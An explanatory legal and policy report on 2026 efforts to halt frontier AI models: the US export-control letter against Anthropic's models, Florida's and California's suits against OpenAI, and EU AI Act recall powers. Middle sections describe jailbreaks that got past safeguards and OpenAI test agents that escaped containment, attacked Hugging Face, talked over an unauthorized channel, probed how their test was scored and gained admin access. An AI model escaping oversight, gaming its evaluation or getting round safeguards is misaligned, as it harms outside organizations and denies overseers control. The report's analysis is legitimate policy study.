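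The letter arrived on a Friday at 5:21 pm, Washington time. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

| Event | Date | Time from the order |
|---|---|---|
| Release of both models | 9 June | 3 days before |
| Amazon's chief executive calls officials | 11 June, as reported | 1 day before |
| Letter reaches Anthropic | 12 June, 5:21 pm | 0 |
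| Both models offline for all users | 12 June | Hours |
| An Anthropic customer sues | 23 June | 11 days |
| Approved organizations may use Mythos 5 again | 26 June | 14 days |
| Lutnick withdraws the controls | 30 June | 18 days |
| Fable 5 returns to the public | 1 July | 19 days |

The order came one day after the reported call and three days after the release, faster than Brazil's order against Meta or Italy's against ChatGPT. The public had used Fable 5 for three days before losing access to it for 19 days.

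### A letter instead of a hearing

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules. Writing a new rule for everyone is slow, but BIS can send one company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on that company. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

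Florida and California have had to ask courts to restrain OpenAI, but Lutnick could act without a judge, a hearing, prior notice or the involvement of other departments. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026), though the State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary licence applications.

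Bloomberg obtained the letter, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". In export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organization incorporated abroad. The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States because, under the "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

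The order was formally a licence requirement, not a ban. Anthropic could have applied for licences, but it could hardly have done so for each foreign user of a product that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

Export control orders are harder to challenge in court than most federal agency decisions. Most companies that sue an agency rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court strike down decisions that are arbitrary or badly explained, but the U.S. Code exempts most export control decisions from the act's rules on procedure and court review. A company can still argue that the department exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. It has to obey the order in the meantime, because a wilful breach of export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison.

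### Is using a chatbot an export?

When someone uses Fable 5, a question travels to a server and an answer comes back. The model's weights stay where they are. Rozenshtein considers three things that the government might claim to be controlling:

- *The weights.* They fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers it might need to repair the safeguards.
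- *Dangerous answers.* Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items. An answer that helped someone build such a tool might therefore count. This argument supports blocking certain answers, and it justifies blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters do not work.
- *Any use of the running model.* The United States has not traditionally treated foreigners' use of online software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not reach that far.

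Lutnick's letter took the broadest approach, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the main objection to it. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Its rules also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports. However, a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original program from object code.

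The department would probably reply that access allows "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on huge numbers of another model's answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay answers that if laborious copying does not make providing object code a release, it should not make providing access to a model one either. The comparison is good, though distilling a model may be considerably easier than reconstructing a large program.

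The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have invoked an exception for software that is already widely available. That argument looks weaker because Anthropic had sold access to Fable 5 without publishing the model.

Lutnick's choice of legal provisions was also odd. One concerns military intelligence users connected with a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, yet he applied it to people from Canada and Britain. Another allows interim controls on emerging technology. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked him whether he had followed the consultation process attached to that power, what evidence there was of a military intelligence risk, and what the criteria were for lifting the order.

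Adding the models to the public list of controlled items would have been more usual. A Biden administration rule had created a category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, thought there was at least a plausible legal framework for the order. The Harvard essay, published afterward, calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

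### Why everyone lost access

OpenAI had complied with the Italian order by geoblocking Italy. Anthropic could not do the same, because Lutnick's order depended on a person's legal status as well as their location. Read literally, the order covered an American on holiday in Rome, because it required a licence for any destination outside the United States. An IP address could have identified that user. But the order also covered an Italian student in Boston, whom an IP address could not have identified as a foreign national.

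Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Even a passport check at sign-up would not have been enough, because many people reach the model through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig points out that a sales platform, a coding tool or an autonomous agent may pass along requests from a customer's foreign staff without Anthropic knowing who they are.

The total shutdown was less inevitable for Mythos 5. Only a small number of organizations had that model, and two weeks later Lutnick restored access for a list of approved organizations. But he also had to exempt those organizations' foreign employees, an exemption Anthropic had no power to grant on 12 June.

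The people who lost access included many whom the US government had no reason to fear:

- Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was evaluating the two models when it lost them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).
- Allied governments had been using Mythos models to look for weaknesses in critical systems, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts.
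- Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, employed developers in Canada who could no longer do their work.
- Anthropic's own foreign employees were barred too, even if their job was safety.

Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, so most lost an upgrade and not their only AI system.

Hardly any of the people the order cut off were plausible attackers. How much of the danger it removed is disputed. Anthropic later tested several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same software flaws that Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5. All of those models stayed online. If Anthropic is right, the order removed only a small part of the danger it was meant to address.

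Nationality was also a poor guide to who was dangerous. An American criminal can use a way past a safeguard as easily as a foreign one can, but the order did not mention American criminals. The criterion makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about foreign intelligence services. Export law would have pushed them towards it anyway, because it gives the department power over foreigners' access, not over dangerous software in general.

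### What the government told Anthropic

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. That evening, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. The company had found a report it believed was the basis of the order. It said that the flaws Fable 5 had identified were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too.

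Sacks described the same finding as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He presented the order as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put a consumer product ahead of safety. His claim that officials first asked for a fix weakens the idea that the order came without warning. It is still consistent with Anthropic's complaint, since officials could have asked orally and then sent a letter containing no evidence.

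The concern had some independent support. Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute wrote on 9 June that his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Anthropic responded to such worries in general terms, saying that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak but that someone probably would eventually find one for any developer's model.

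On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had gone beyond identifying flaws and demonstrated how an attacker could use one. Every other model Anthropic tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This is the best public evidence on how serious the finding was, and it favours Anthropic. However, the company ran the tests itself, and the comparison covers only what Amazon found, not what a more persistent attacker might have obtained.

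Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it fits poorly with Kessler's account, though strong safeguards can still have one serious gap.

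### Safety measure or punishment?

Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the administration. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. He welcomed the June order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. That made critics suspect a political motive.

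Later court rulings on the Pentagon dispute were split. On 27 August, District Judge Rita Lin found that officials had acted illegally and had wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). A divided federal appeals court in Washington then ruled for the Pentagon in a parallel case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Neither case concerned the export order. The administration's approach to OpenAI later in June suggests it was worried about powerful hacking models in general, although it treated OpenAI more gently.

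Few critics argued that the government should have no power to stop a model. Two days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside testing revealed unacceptable risks. Anthropic objected to the process and the threshold. It wanted a statutory procedure "grounded in technical facts", and warned that withdrawing models over every narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written by a supporter of AI oversight, calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

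The government can argue that it had to act quickly, because a public consultation would have been useless if Fable 5 really had given hostile states a new means of attack. That justifies a temporary order on incomplete evidence, but it doesn't explain why Lutnick gave no reasons, even confidentially, and set no date for a review. The Garante's emergency order against ChatGPT at least listed the alleged violations and needed the board's approval to stay in force.

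The order damaged foreign confidence in American AI. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others' technology can be "unplugged overnight". Just Security notes that the order came, awkwardly, a week after a presidential memorandum instructed US security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system on which American forces depend. The order made Anthropic disable AI systems on which US allies depended. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, found the order "baffling" because the same government had been loosening controls on chip sales to China.

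### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June in which Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply the model to organizations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use it. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes these organizations as major US companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline for another five days, perhaps because it was the one anyone could buy.

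He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day. Anthropic was then still negotiating with the government over wider access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including foreign ones, so the government still had influence over who could use that model after the formal controls ended.

The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. It also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding and debugging.

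This repair was far narrower than the order. It restricted one type of request, whoever made it, and left the rest of the model available. The government might have obtained the same fix without a shutdown if it had been able to order Anthropic to tighten the filter by a deadline. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States lacks such proportionate remedies. But if Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5, the shutdown may have made the company act quickly.

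Anthropic also made broader promises. Before widely releasing a model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will give the government access to the model and its safeguards. It will also report important bypasses to officials and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It presents these as its own commitments, some of which build on work that predated the order, so it is unclear how many Lutnick demanded.

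Anthropic also began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a technique on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. A shared scale might have helped in June, when Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about whether they were looking at a cyber weapon or routine defensive work.

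### A customer sues

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that the models count as "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

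Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", wording that closely follows the American test for an injunction. It argued that AI was advancing so fast that a company could never catch up after a suspension. A judge would have had to weigh that harm against the government's national security claims, as in the Navy sonar case.

Lutnick withdrew the controls seven days after Legion sued, leaving little for an injunction to stop. The Australian government had similarly dropped individual Robodebt claims before a court could rule on them. Lutnick's withdrawal therefore seems to leave open, for the next company that receives a letter, whether remote access to a model is an export.

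Anthropic had good reason to negotiate. It had sued over the supply chain designation in March and waited until late August for Judge Lin's decision. Talks with Commerce restored Fable 5 in less than three weeks. When journalists asked about Legion's lawsuit, the company pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter.

### Two softer steps in the same month

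Ten days before the letter, President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a framework for early government access to AI models and a classified test of the models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

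The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. Although Lutnick's letter imposed a licence requirement on a newly released model, it probably did not legally contradict the order. Trump had declined to create a new licensing power, but he had not given up the powers export law already provided.

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science, asked OpenAI before the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to limit access to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American developer before a launch. OpenAI agreed and opened a preview on 26 June. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that around 20 organizations were given access.

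OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company announced on 7 July that it would release the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

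| | Executive order | Request to OpenAI | Letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding on the developer | No | No | Yes |
| When it applies | Before release to trusted partners | Before public release | After release |
| Outside access in the meantime | Government testers | About 20 organizations | None for 14 days, then approved users of Mythos 5 |
| Length | Up to 30 days | 13 days | 19 days for Fable 5 |

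The request to OpenAI was not a legal halt, because it was not binding and the public was not yet using GPT-5.6. It was also much less disruptive than the order to Anthropic, because no customer had built a product on the model.

It is unclear how voluntary this was. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied that OpenAI had needed approval: "No such permission is required or granted". That was formally correct, but OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after the government had shown that it could halt a model already on sale. When a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward, he answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

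## Florida and California ask courts to restrain OpenAI

The attorneys general of Florida and California cannot stop OpenAI's models with a letter, as Lutnick stopped Anthropic's, so they have to persuade judges. On 28 September 2026, Florida requested a temporary injunction that would, among other things, keep OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. California sued on 16 November over how the company tests its models. Neither state is publicly known to have obtained an order by early December.

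### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on experimental models in a test environment that should have contained them. The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and that their main goal seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the test, not to steal the answers. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI maintains that it learned it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations'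 resources.

The agents were an internal deployment, meaning OpenAI was using its own models inside the company and not in a product, so switching off ChatGPT would not have prevented the attack. Only an order covering OpenAI's research could have done that. Florida and California are now seeking such an order, and the European Commission has made inquiries into the same incidents.

### Florida's motion

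Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI on 1 June, before the attack. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a complaint of more than 80 pages against five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The complaint relies mainly on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a general consumer protection law. Uthmeier also alleges negligence and public nuisance, among other things, and wants damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

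The June complaint alleged that ChatGPT helped people commit suicide or attack others, according to *Florida Attorney General Seeks Halt to OpenAI Development* (Rohrer, 2026). Police say that the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 had asked the chatbot about weapons, ammunition and where on campus to find the most victims. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT only responded to his questions and did not encourage him. In reply to the lawsuit, the company also pointed to its protections for minors, including an age-estimation tool and a more protective version for anyone whose age is uncertain, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*.

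The case then spent part of the summer in federal court. OpenAI wanted to keep it away from a state jury, as Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports. In July it was before Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce, and Uthmeier was trying to return it to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). He had succeeded by mid-September, according to Dickerson (2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

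Two weeks later, Uthmeier filed his motion in the Highlands County circuit court. He asked the court to stop OpenAI from:

- developing AI models without independent safety mechanisms;
- letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT;
- collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards;
- giving ChatGPT human attributes, such as first-person language, or having it prolong conversations to keep users engaged;
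- falsely advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable.

He cited as evidence the Hugging Face attack, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian health portal.

His most unusual argument is that OpenAI's own people want restraint. He quoted Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, who had warned that month of "a meaningful risk" that AI causes an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He also relied on an OpenAI essay, "An Alien Mind", and an open letter from 1,300 AI industry employees. Both call for enforced slowdowns if necessary, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). Florida argued that the company's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast"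 (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026).

This is good evidence that the danger is real, since a company has little reason to exaggerate the risks of its own work to a court, though it may have some reason to exaggerate them to investors. It is much weaker evidence of consent, because someone who wants the government to slow every developer has not agreed to stop alone while competitors continue. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, made this point when he said the company wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". He also said that safe development starts with what companies do themselves. OpenAI had recently announced that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

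The court had not decided Florida's motion as of the latest report, on 29 September. By 5 December, 68 days after the filing, no news of a hearing or ruling had appeared. The benefit claimants in Idaho and Arkansas got their first interim orders within 16 days of suing.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. He sued in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, at least 108 days after the attack. The lawsuit relies on public nuisance and on the state's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

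Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while knowing that its precautions were inadequate. He also objects that the company deliberately omits or removes safeguards during experiments. This practice is easier to defend than the rest, because nobody can measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to hack, so some tests need a version without the usual restrictions. But removing those restrictions makes containment and monitoring more important, and the attack showed that OpenAI's were not good enough.

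According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta alleges that the company would not give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered his subpoenas largely with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. In one incident, agents gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI. The 80 cases may differ greatly in seriousness. Walker and Lotz cite an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, a much broader category. According to that report, most of those investigated so far had caused no known harm outside the companies.

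The complaint seeks abatement (an order to remove the nuisance), an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. Its title does not mention an interim order, and in California a preliminary injunction normally requires a separate motion. News coverage up to 23 November, the date of The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), does not mention such a motion. Unless Bonta files one, OpenAI need not change anything until the case is decided or settled.

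California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total would depend on how a judge counted violations. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. If the judge instead counted every Californian whom OpenAI had misled about its safeguards, and there were one million of them, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot", according to the *Los Angeles Times*, but that does not answer the charge that it misled anyone. It may argue that it could not have foreseen what its agents would do. In a private lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting, it has similarly said that it could not have known the gunman's plans, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence would be harder to maintain here because no outsider misused the product.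 OpenAI chose the models and built the environment, and Bonta alleges that the company had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

### Consumer law and public nuisance

Both states are relying on general laws rather than laws written for AI. The privacy group EPIC welcomes this approach in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, on the grounds that no law exempts AI. General laws let a state act without waiting for its legislature, but a judge then has to decide how far they apply to AI.

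Consumer law applies readily to advertising. If OpenAI calls ChatGPT safe and it is not, a judge can ban the claim without settling any larger question about AI. Consumer law is poorly suited to stopping development, because OpenAI has not deceived consumers about a model it has never sold or advertised. Bonta partly avoids this problem by arguing that OpenAI misled people about its testing, but the obvious remedy for a false statement about testing is an order to stop making it.

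A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as a road, a river or clean air. A court can order whoever is responsible to end it, even if no individual victim has sued. Florida calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man", as quoted by Slashdot.

American courts disagree about how far this idea extends to products. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling that made paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes because they had promoted it while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, reasoning that nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products.

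The attack on Hugging Face resembles pollution more than a defective product. Hugging Face had not bought the agents or agreed to the test, and the harm spread from OpenAI's premises to someone else's. In 1907 the US Supreme Court held that Georgia was entitled to an injunction against copper smelters in Tennessee whose fumes were killing forests in Georgia. That case helps Florida answer the objection that OpenAI does its research in another state, although Georgia sued in the Supreme Court rather than before one of its own county judges.

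A public nuisance must affect a considerable number of people, so OpenAI's best reply is that an attack on one company is a private wrong, for which that company can sue. Bonta answers that every computer connected to the internet is at risk, and that governments and businesses should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from OpenAI's experiments. His argument is plausible if the 80 incidents include many other attacks on outsiders, but much weaker if most of them ended inside OpenAI's own network.

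### Would Florida pass the injunction test?

Florida's courts use a slightly different list of questions from the federal one, and ask separately whether money would be an adequate remedy. The four federal questions still cover most of the dispute. A party seeking a federal order must make "a clear showing" on each of them, according to a filing in another case against OpenAI reproduced by Docket Alarm (2025).

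Uthmeier is much more likely to win some of his requests than others. He has very direct evidence against OpenAI's advertising, because he can compare it with the company's own published accounts of models bypassing their restraints. His request to halt development is much weaker. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) asked the court in June to stop practices "in the State of Florida", but OpenAI does at least some of its development elsewhere and may do none in Florida.

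To show irreparable harm, Florida can point to people who have already died, since money cannot reverse a death. If a model escaped human control, there might be no one left to compensate. But the Supreme Court held in the Navy sonar case that irreparable harm must be likely, and "a meaningful risk" may fall short of that. Florida weakened its position by writing that none of OpenAI's agents has shut down a power grid "yet". It also requested the injunction 119 days after suing and at least 59 days after the attack. In Minnesota, a judge held a similar delay against xAI, though Uthmeier can attribute part of Florida's delay to the time the case spent in federal court.

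OpenAI's training pause makes immediate harm less likely while it lasts. But Florida courts have sometimes presumed irreparable harm when a public authority sues to enforce a law that protects the public. If the judge applies that presumption, Florida may no longer face its largest problem, which is showing such harm.

The pause also affects the balance of hardships. If OpenAI is already waiting for better safeguards, an order to wait for independent ones should do it fairly little harm. But under an injunction, OpenAI would need a judge's permission to end a pause that it can now end when it chooses. Developers release new models every few months, so a long wait could permanently lose it customers and staff. Florida's court rules let a judge excuse the state from posting a bond, so OpenAI might have no bond to claim against if the injunction turned out to be a mistake.

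Whether an injunction would serve the public interest depends mainly on what OpenAI's competitors would do. Florida can argue that fewer dangerous experiments are better than more, and that the court has to start with the company in front of it. OpenAI can argue that development would move to laboratories with no injunction and possibly worse precautions, and that a legislature should decide the question for the whole industry. OpenAI's argument is stronger against a long halt, but it is a weak defense for a laboratory whose agents are breaking into other people's computers this month.

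A judge can grant the motion in part. The orders on advertising and young children's data look achievable, while a general stop on new models looks unlikely on these grounds. A narrower order about dangerous experiments would have a better chance, but Uthmeier did not ask for one.

### What would the judge order OpenAI to do?

An injunction has to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids. Suppose OpenAI takes an existing model, trains it for another two weeks on programming tasks, and runs a thousand copies as test agents. If that counts as developing a new model, the order would stop much of the company's daily work, including some safety work. If it doesn't, OpenAI could repeat the July experiment without breaking the order.

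A limit on computing power, like the one in California's 2025 statute, would be easier to apply. But the danger in July came partly from how OpenAI ran its agents, and a model below the limit can still escape from a badly built test. A better order would set conditions on the experiments themselves. It could bar OpenAI from running agents capable of hacking unless an outside examiner has approved the containment, someone is watching in real time, and staff can cut the connection. It could also require OpenAI to report any escape to the court within a day.

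The judge would then have to decide who counts as independent. Florida's motion refers to "third-party approved safety guardrails", but no licensed profession inspects AI laboratories as engineers inspect lifts and boilers. METR, which investigated the July attack, would be an obvious candidate, but it is a small research group and might not have enough staff to approve every experiment. The judge could appoint an expert, often called a special master, to choose examiners, settle disputes and read the logs.

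Supervision would be the weakest part of a court order. A training run isn't visible from outside a data centre, so the court would depend on records that OpenAI produces, and Bonta's experience with his subpoenas is not encouraging. Judge Winmill came to doubt that courts were good at supervising even the repair of Idaho's benefits formula, and OpenAI's models change much faster than that formula.

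If OpenAI violated an injunction, a judge could hold it in contempt and fine it for each day the violation continued. The fine would have to be large to work, since a million kroner a day did not stop Meta's advertising in Norway. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that Florida's motion also names Altman. This gives Florida an advantage over the Norwegian regulator, because Altman could be punished personally for disobeying an injunction against him. OpenAI would probably dispute a Florida court's authority over research done elsewhere. Bonta would not have that problem, since he sued in the company's home city.

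### Free speech and federal law

Some of Florida's requests are more open to a First Amendment challenge than others. Forbidding a chatbot to write in the first person would regulate speech, so a judge would need a strong reason to order it. Banning minors from using the chatbot would also restrict what they can read. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, although in 2025 it allowed Texas to require age checks on pornography sites. The First Amendment gives false advertising no comparable protection.

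OpenAI might argue that writing and training software is expression protected by the First Amendment. That argument could help it against a ban on all new models, but it wouldn't help much against an order about containment, because breaking into another company's servers is conduct, whatever the agents write to one another while doing it. The same constitutional question has come up in the private litigation over the university shooting, where a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

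Pre-emption is the rule that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, or where Congress has reserved a subject for itself. To invoke it, OpenAI would need to cite a federal law. Walker and Lotz observe that the federal government has declined to enact guardrails for AI, and the absence of a federal law does not normally stop a state from applying its own. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but a presidential order cannot cancel a state's consumer protection statute.

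The defence is stronger against the request about children's data. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act already governs such data and overrides inconsistent state rules. Uthmeier accuses OpenAI of violating that act, so he can reply that he is asking only for what the act requires.

A halt on development would raise a more awkward conflict with the federal government. Federal officials intervened in the release of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June, and they might object if a county judge in Florida decided when OpenAI could build its next one, especially if they wanted the model for defence. They could ask the judge to refuse the order on national security grounds, and the Navy sonar case suggests that the judge would take that argument seriously. But an order limited to how OpenAI contains its experiments would not interfere with the federal decisions in June,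 because none of them regulated containment.

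## The European Union's power to restrict or recall an AI model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 expressly provides for taking an AI model off the market, whereas Florida and California have to apply consumer and nuisance law to OpenAI's experiments. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the act against the companies behind the most capable models since 2 August 2026, but it has not yet restricted or recalled a model. By early December it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that attacked outside organizations, and was reportedly preparing formal investigations.

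### The usual route to a recall

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform a wide range of tasks and serve as the basis for many products. The Act imposes extra duties on models with "systemic risk". Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the definition, which covers risks that come from a model's advanced capabilities, significantly affect the EU through the model's reach or its effects on matters such as public health or security, and could spread widely. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in California's statute. The provider of a model with systemic risk, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

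*Article 88* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce these rules, which it does through its AI Office. National authorities can ask it to act. The European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* contain the official text of the route it would normally follow:

1. The Commission requests documents or other information from the provider. Each request sets its own deadline.
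2. The AI Office evaluates the model after consulting a board of national representatives. It can do so if the information was insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.
3. The AI Office holds a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare the matter closed.
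4. The Commission requests measures. It can tell the provider to comply with the Act, to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The evaluation could be very intrusive. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules, lets inspectors demand whatever access the provider's employees have, including access to the model's weights. Inspectors can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal how they are testing the model.

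Few of these steps are compulsory. The AI Office "may" hold a dialogue before the fourth step or either of the first two. Article 93 requires an evaluation before the Commission requests measures to reduce a systemic risk, but not before it requests a restriction or recall. Read literally, the article requires more evidence for requesting a better safety filter than for requesting a recall. A court would probably not accept that result, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and Article 93 allows only what is "necessary and appropriate".

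Article 94 also gives the provider the procedural rights that manufacturers have under EU product law. The authority must state its reasons and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts. If the matter is too urgent, the authority can act first and hear the provider afterwards.

### Interim measures

The procedural rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They let the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the provider has broken the Act. The Commission set no minimum notice period for such an order.

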